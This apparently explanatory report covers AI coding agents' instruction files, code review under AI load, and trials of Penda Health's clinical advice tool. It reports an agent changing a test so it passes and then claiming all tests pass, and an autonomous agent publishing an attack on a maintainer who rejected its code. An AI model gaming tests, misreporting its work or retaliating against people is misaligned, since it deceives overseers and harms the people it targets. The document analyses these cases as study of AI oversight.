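Permission requests concern single actions, but most teams also check finished work. A developer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this review at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

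The company reached its target in the tenth month, when active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2. AI may not have caused the whole increase. Developers started using it at different times, so the researchers could compare each one's change in output with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. They estimated that a developer's own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase happened across all developers at the same time, and the researchers can't tell from the data how much of it was due to AI.

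The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more code than before, which the percentages don't show. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. About 65 of those got a written comment from a colleague, up from 39, but 99 got no human review, up from 11. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and mostly handled the extra load by approving without comment.

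The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that such measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be easy to maintain. A team may discover only a year later that nobody understands part of its product.

Reviewers also use AI to keep up. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. It also adds work, since 89 per cent said they check whether its comments are valid. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source projects by AI developers, human review was typically about 8 percentage points less common for pull requests with traces of AI. The gap disappeared when the researchers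 weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it.

Code review catches errors, but it also teaches new developers many of a team's norms. A comment such as "we don't do it that way here" is a mild sanction that comes with an explanation. They learn nothing from a silent approval. An agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier reviews can't learn from the comments either, so many teams write their norms down for their agents.

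### A rule file and its revisions

Projects that write rules for coding agents usually put them in a plain text file called AGENTS.md, which sits in the project's main folder and which the agent reads before it starts. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular and active projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in October 2026. It found at least one of these files in 26.3 per cent of them, and in 59.6 per cent of the 89 most popular.

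Suppose the file for the scheduling assistant contains two rules:

```
Store all meeting times in UTC.
Run all tests before opening a pull request.
```

In March, an agent can't get a test for the São Paulo call to pass. It changes the time that the test expects by an hour and reports that all tests pass, and the next call starts an hour late. The developer who finds the error asks the agent to suggest a rule, and it suggests this one:

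```
Never edit tests.
```

The rule would have prevented the mistake, but it would also stop the agent from updating tests when the team changes what the software should do. The developer rewrites it:

```
Don't change the result a test expects just to make the test pass.
If you think the test is wrong, say why in the pull request and wait.
Reason: in March, an edited test hid a one-hour error in the São Paulo call.
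```

This is a co-developed norm on a small scale. The agent's mistake prompted it and the agent wrote the first draft, but a person decided what it should say.

Real files cover similar topics. In Zarzycki's census, the median project's instructions were 818 words long, and about half the projects told agents to verify their work before declaring it done. Of the files with rules on writing tests, 4.9 per cent forbade weakening a test to make it pass. Reasons like the one in the example are rare. About 74 per cent of instructions gave no reason, and only 10.8 per cent of projects cited an incident or other evidence anywhere. The figures for particular topics are rough, because Claude models sorted the statements by topic and agreed with the human reviewer on the broad subject only about half the time. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 files from projects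 that already used agents, and found that 75.9 per cent explained how to test the code but only 14.8 per cent mentioned security.

Agents help write these files. In Zarzycki's census, about a quarter of the changes to them carried a marker left by a coding agent. Many tools leave no marker, so the true share is probably higher. The markers also don't show which words the agent wrote. In *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), 37.6 per cent of revisions to "skills", the instructions that agents load for particular tasks, had the signature of an agent or another automated program.

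Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, an independent researcher who manages his own records with three agent tools, lets them add log entries freely but must approve any change to a rule. This precaution is sensible because an agent that could edit its own rules might weaken one it had just broken.

Mistakes are a common reason for revising the files. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) classifies 48.2 per cent of changes to the instructions for GitHub's Copilot as reactions to problems. Changes to CLAUDE.md more often accompanied changes to the project. The study advises teams to check whether the instructions contributed to a failure before adding a rule. Many teams probably skip this check. In a survey that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites, 78 per cent of developers had changed rules to correct AI errors, most often by adding a prohibition, as the agent did in the example.

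### Whether the files help

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents on 138 real tasks from 12 projects, with and without the instruction files that the projects' developers had written. These files improved the success rate by 2.4 per cent on average, which could easily be chance. Files that the agents generated lowered it slightly, which could also be chance. Both kinds made the agents explore and test more, and the generated ones raised costs by more than a fifth.

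The agents did follow the instructions, however. When a file mentioned a certain tool for managing software packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. This matters because the study counted a task as a success if the code passed its tests, and an agent can pass every test while ignoring many of a team's norms. A team may want short pull requests or a particular tool, for example, because these suit the people who maintain the code. The files therefore seem to work for teaching norms. Gloaguen and colleagues similarly conclude that developers should leave out general descriptions of the project and include only requirements the agent couldn't find elsewhere.

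Agents can also follow instruction files too faithfully. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects in which AGENTS.md contradicted the existing code. Claude Code's choices matched the code in only 7.5 per cent of cases, and those of OpenAI's Codex in 0.8 per cent. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to fit the outdated file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed. A new colleague who noticed that everybody did things differently from the handbook would probably suspect that the handbook was out of date. With one added sentence, the agents followed the code in 91.4 per cent of cases and reported the conflicts they found.

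A rule can become unnecessary even if the code doesn't change, because a newer agent may not make the mistake the rule was meant to prevent. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five past failures, with and without the fixes he had introduced for them. A newer model completed four of the tasks, and in three of those it didn't repeat the failure even without the fix. He ran each test only three times on one person's files, so the result is only suggestive. But few developers seem to check whether newer models still need their rules. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, only 0.4 per cent of revision descriptions mentioned a model version.

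The files therefore tend to grow. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a study of 1,867 projects by Kushal Chakrabarti, which found that the files more than tripled in length on average and that older instructions were less likely to disappear. According to *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), Chakrabarti also found that recording the reason for an instruction helps agents follow the instruction and makes it easier to remove later. The note about the São Paulo call would let a later developer test whether a newer agent still makes that mistake. Without the note, she would have to guess why the rule was there and would probably leave it in.

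### An agent's answer to a rejection

A project's rules also have to cover agents that its members never invited. Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request that would have made the library slightly faster. Scott Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that after he rejected it, the agent researched him and published an article attacking his character. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

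Matplotlib rejected the code for two reasons. It requires a person to be involved in any new contribution, to limit the work for its volunteers. The task was also a "good first issue", one that maintainers set aside so that beginners can learn how to contribute. Shambaugh had spent longer describing the problem and measuring the possible gain than he would have needed to fix it himself. An agent that completes such a task defeats its purpose, even if its code is good. The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth having anyway.

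The agent correctly understood why Shambaugh had turned it away, which the models in NormGym often failed to do. It then contested the rule instead of adjusting to it. That can be legitimate, and many people think a project should judge code on its merits. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its article. But the agent attacked the person who applied the rule, which would be unacceptable even if the rule were wrong.

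The agent's operator came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for agents that work without supervision, and the operator guided it mostly with short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's character came from a text file called SOUL.md, which Shambaugh published in full. The file included an instruction to have strong opinions, along with the lines "Don't stand down" and "Don't be an asshole". The last of these evidently had little effect.

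The agent was allowed to edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. If the first explanation is right, the operator and possibly the agent had written rules for dealing with strangers who had no say in them.

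### Rules for visiting agents

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) examined 118 open-source projects with AI policies and found that 78 per cent allow contributions made with AI and 22 per cent discourage them. About half require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 74 per cent require human oversight.

*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) reports that projects largely forbid agents that work alone, even when their policies are otherwise favourable to AI. Starship, a tool for customising the command line, bans contributions from OpenClaw or "any other unsupervised autonomous agent". At least one project, however, has dropped its ban on AI-generated pull requests and added guidance to AGENTS.md.

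The projects disagree about how to credit an agent. Among those in Zarzycki's census with rules on commit messages, the short notes that accompany each change, 7.5 per cent forbid naming an AI as a contributor and about half as many require it. For pull requests, more projects require disclosure (5.8 per cent) than forbid it (1.9 per cent). An agent that always or never names itself will break some projects' rules, so it has to read each project's rules before it contributes.

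Bans are hard to enforce against an agent whose operator is unknown. Closing a pull request has no consequence for the agent, but a volunteer has to read it first. If a named person has to take responsibility for each contribution, the maintainers at least have someone to reprimand, and that person has a reputation to lose.

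## Clinics in Nairobi: shared judgement in primary care

In a clinic, a named person answers for every decision, unlike in an open-source project dealing with an anonymous agent. In Kenya that person is often a clinical officer, who trains for three years, completes a one-year internship, and then diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor in the room. Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, gives its clinical officers a tool called AI Consult, in which a language model reads their notes during the visit and points out possible mistakes. AI Consult only advises, so it is not an agent, but its users must also decide whose judgement should prevail.

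*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a clinic visit by a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. The laboratory had found no parasites, but the clinician prescribed metronidazole, a drug for parasites and certain bacteria. The clinician then saw a red warning that the child didn't need it, removed the drug, and kept the rehydration salts and zinc.

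### A button that confident clinicians didn't press

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that its use rose from 4 to 47 per cent of visits in eight months, helped by training and encouragement from colleagues. Some clinicians used it only for complex cases and skipped it when a case looked familiar. Any adviser that waits for a request has this weakness, because someone who is confident but wrong sees no reason to ask.

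In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits from the summer of 2024 in which clinicians had used the button to ask for advice. The advice was in line with local guidelines 99 per cent of the time, but 7.8 per cent of the responses contained something potentially harmful. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 per cent of visits. They followed 58 per cent of the potentially harmful advice, at least in part, but only 22 per cent of the beneficial advice.

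There may be a less alarming explanation for this than clinicians trusting bad advice more than good. When the researchers re-examined the 37 responses with major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician can follow such advice without changing the plan, whereas good advice usually requires a change.

### Fitting the tool to the clinic

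Penda rebuilt AI Consult in January 2025 so that it runs automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on, the model (GPT-4o) checks what they have written so far. A green tick means it found no concerns. A yellow bell means it has advice, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red warning covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it. They can then change their decision or keep it.

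Some of the first version's mistakes came from a lack of local knowledge. It read "FGC" as female genital circumcision, when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It flagged a blood oxygen level of 95 per cent as abnormal, although that can be normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that it recommended drugs they couldn't get in Kenya, and that its advice on fluids for dehydration differed from the national protocol.

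Penda wrote the local context into the model's instructions rather than retraining the model. This context included which diseases are common, what the Kenyan guidelines recommend and which tests a clinic can do. For example, the instructions require measuring the upper-arm circumference of children between six months and five years to check for malnutrition. Penda also instructed the model not to fault clinicians for omitting tests that only a hospital would do. This helped, but some clinicians still wanted a closer match with Kenyan guidelines, for instance on meningitis and heart attacks.

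Deciding what deserved a red warning was harder. Penda made missing vital signs a red matter because clinicians can hardly choose tests without them. In early trials, the tool also showed red for gaps in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues considered these warnings reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too large a change in how clinicians worked, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Penda also first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was uncomfortable taking it back. Clinical guidelines don't cover this discomfort, and Penda learned about it only by testing the tool with its staff.

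### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study's headline count is 39,849 visits, but the two groups in its own table add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows the results from March onwards, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool.

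| Part of the visit | Relative fall in errors | Visits for each error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35 to 29 per cent, and the share with a treatment error from about 57 to 49 per cent. The tool made a real difference, but most errors remained.

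The physicians saw only the written record, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more. Part of the improvement in history-taking may therefore come from clinicians recording questions they had always asked. This matters less for treatment, because a prescription in the record is usually one the patient received. The physicians also often disagreed in their ratings. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of physicians reached 0.23 on whether a diagnosis was wrong and 0.22 on treatment. Since they didn't know which clinicians had the tool, their disagreement would tend to hide an effect rather than create one. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

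In the first month, treatment errors had been only 4 per cent lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda tracked how many visits were "left in red", meaning that the tool's last check of some part of the record still found a serious problem. The tool also ran invisibly for clinicians without access, so Penda could calculate the rate for both groups. At first it was 35 to 40 per cent in both, so the warnings were having little effect.

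Penda then had respected colleagues in each clinic explain what the tool was good and bad at. Managers coached clinicians individually and told each one how their left-in-red rate compared with everyone else's. They also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had collected the medicine. By the end of the study, the left-in-red rate had fallen to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and remained at 40 per cent among the others. Coaching probably explains much of the fall, but Penda had also adjusted the tool's thresholds and cut its average response time to under three seconds, and the study can't separate the effects of these changes.

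The clinicians' habits changed too. The share of visits in which the first check of at least one part was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent in the group with AI Consult, but barely changed in the other group. Clinicians had evidently learned to avoid some warnings, either by practising better medicine or by writing notes that passed the model's checks. One clinician thought that colleagues without the tool had also begun to write better notes. If so, the tool was changing norms across the clinic, and the comparison between the groups understates its effect.

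### Little change for patients

Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8 per cent said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of those whose clinicians did not have it. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 38 per cent of patients answered.

Among the cases Penda reviewed, two patients died, one in each group. The reviewers thought that following AI Consult's warnings might have prevented both deaths. One clinician was in the group without access, so the warnings stayed hidden. The other visit took place in the first weeks, when red warnings did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

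A larger team, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, then ran a trial focused on patient outcomes, published in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned hospital referral, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

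Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the group with AI Consult and 2.0 per cent in the other, but the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, accounted for 23 per cent of the AI Consult group and 9 per cent of the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that AI Consult lowered the odds of failure by 23 per cent, with a plausible range from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, but not a smaller effect. By this measure, even a perfect adviser could have helped only about two patients in every hundred, because the rest had no treatment failure. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

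Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for both diagnosis and treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. But the trial found no clear improvement in the specific practices it measured, such as prescribing antibiotics for fever or diagnosing high blood pressure and malnutrition. Patients in the AI group spent about 15 US cents less on antibiotics, while the model cost about 4 cents per patient to run. Together, the two studies give good evidence that the tool improves the decisions clinicians record, but they do not show whether patients recover better as a result.

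### When two judgements are better than one

Both studies compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't. Neither tested the tool alone, so neither can show complementarity, where a person and a system together do better than either does alone.

Suppose a clinician and a system diagnose the same 100 cases, each a yes-or-no question such as whether a child has pneumonia. The clinician gets 80 right and the system 85, and there are 8 cases that both get wrong.

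| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 73 | 7 |
| Clinician wrong | 12 | 8 |

They disagree on 19 cases, and because the answer is yes or no, one of them must be right each time. A clinician who always chose correctly between the two answers would get 73 + 19 = 92 right. If they choose correctly in a share s of the disagreements, the total is

number right = 73 + 19s

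A clinician who always sides with the system gets 85 right, since the system is right in 12 of the 19 disagreements. To do better, the clinician has to pick the right side in more than 12 of them (63 per cent). Tossing a coin would get 82 or 83 right, which is better than the clinician alone but worse than the system.

How much the clinician and the system can gain together depends on whether they make different mistakes. If the clinician's 20 errors in 100 cases included all 15 of the system's, always choosing the better answer would get only 85 cases right. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on 3 cases (0.20 × 0.15 × 100), and always choosing the better answer would get 97 right.

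People have often failed to judge well enough when to defer. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where they work, combinations did best on creating content and on tasks where people outperformed the AI. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so the result is now mostly of historical interest as a description of AI systems, but people still have difficulty knowing when to defer.

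In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American physicians written cases to diagnose. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Patients find it even harder to use a model's knowledge. In a randomised study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, published in 2026, language models given the full description identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but members of the public who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses this research and advises patients not to use public models for diagnosis for now.

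The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a more encouraging result from a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Mixed groups of people and models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different mistakes. The researchers combined the answers by a fixed rule, so nobody had to judge when to defer. People and models evidently had complementary information, but people in the other studies lacked a good way of using it.

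As models improve, clinicians must judge disagreements more accurately to improve on the system's results. Suppose the system in the example now gets 95 cases right, and the clinician is also wrong in 4 of the 5 cases it misses. They disagree on 17 cases, and the system is right in 16 of them. To do better than the system alone, the clinician would have to choose correctly in all 17, because choosing correctly in 16 (94 per cent) would only match it. Even perfect choices would add only one correct diagnosis. Such a system is no longer a remote possibility. OpenAI reports that scores on HealthBench, its test of medical answers, doubled between GPT-4o and its 2025 model o3, and stronger models now exist.

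### Who should have the last word

The trial contains some evidence for giving AI Consult more authority. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated the advice entirely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4 per cent. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified 72 per cent of the time.

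On those figures, clinicians should have deferred more often. But a system that decided alone would still depend on what somebody had observed and written down. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed, after she heard the abnormal sound through her stethoscope. Clinicians can also have good reasons for overruling the tool. One complained that it showed red for injections even when the notes said the patient vomited everything taken by mouth.

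Responsibility is the stronger argument for leaving the decision with the clinician. In the trial, clinicians kept full responsibility for treatment, and Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. If the tool made the decisions, it would be unclear who had to answer for a bad one. But Penda or OpenAI could accept that responsibility by contract, or a law could assign it to them. The argument therefore depends on present arrangements and doesn't settle what they should be.

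Practical authority can also shift to the tool unnoticed because clinicians remain formally responsible. A clinician who wrongly overrules a red warning has the record of it against them, while one who follows bad advice can point to the tool. When managers also rank clinicians by how many warnings they leave unresolved, deferring becomes safer for the clinician, whether or not it is safer for the patient. Korom told TIME that Penda "probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this". Ranking clinicians by whether experts later agreed with their decisions would encourage better judgement than counting unresolved warnings, though it would cost more.

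Relying on the tool may also weaken the skills that clinicians need to check it. A colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed experienced doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, they found growths in 28 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. The fall in first-time red warnings at Penda suggests the opposite effect, perhaps because clinicians there commit to a plan before they see the advice. Nobody has yet tested how well they work after losing access to the tool. Penda could do so by occasionally hiding the warnings for a week while someone else watches for dangerous cases.

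Patients' own preferences have been studied least. In the trial, median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both groups. Patients learned about the AI tool during the consent process but never saw its screen, and the survey asked about the consultation, not about who should decide. Satisfaction is also an unreliable guide to good care. In Korom and colleagues' study, 7.9 per cent of patients who received an inappropriate medicine went elsewhere for further care, compared with 12.3 per cent of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients apparently came for a medicine and looked for it elsewhere if they didn't get it, so a tool that learned from their satisfaction would learn to overprescribe.

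Patients' wishes still have to count in choices that medicine alone can't settle. Over 40 per cent of the visits in the 2025 study were paid for in cash. A mother with little money may have to go without something else to pay for a blood test that is worth doing under the guidelines, and she may prefer to wait a day and come back if her child gets worse. A more accurate system could tell her how risky waiting is, but it would have no more right than the clinician to choose for her.

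It therefore makes sense to divide authority by the kind of decision, as programmers do when they set the goal and leave the code to an agent. Checking a dose against a child's weight has a right answer, so a system that makes fewer mistakes than people do could reasonably block a dangerous prescription until a second clinician approves it. Whether to pay for a test or travel to a hospital depends on the patient's circumstances as well as the diagnosis. Before extending the system's authority to diagnosis, Penda would need a trial that also scores the system's own answers, to learn whether clinicians are usually right when they overrule it.
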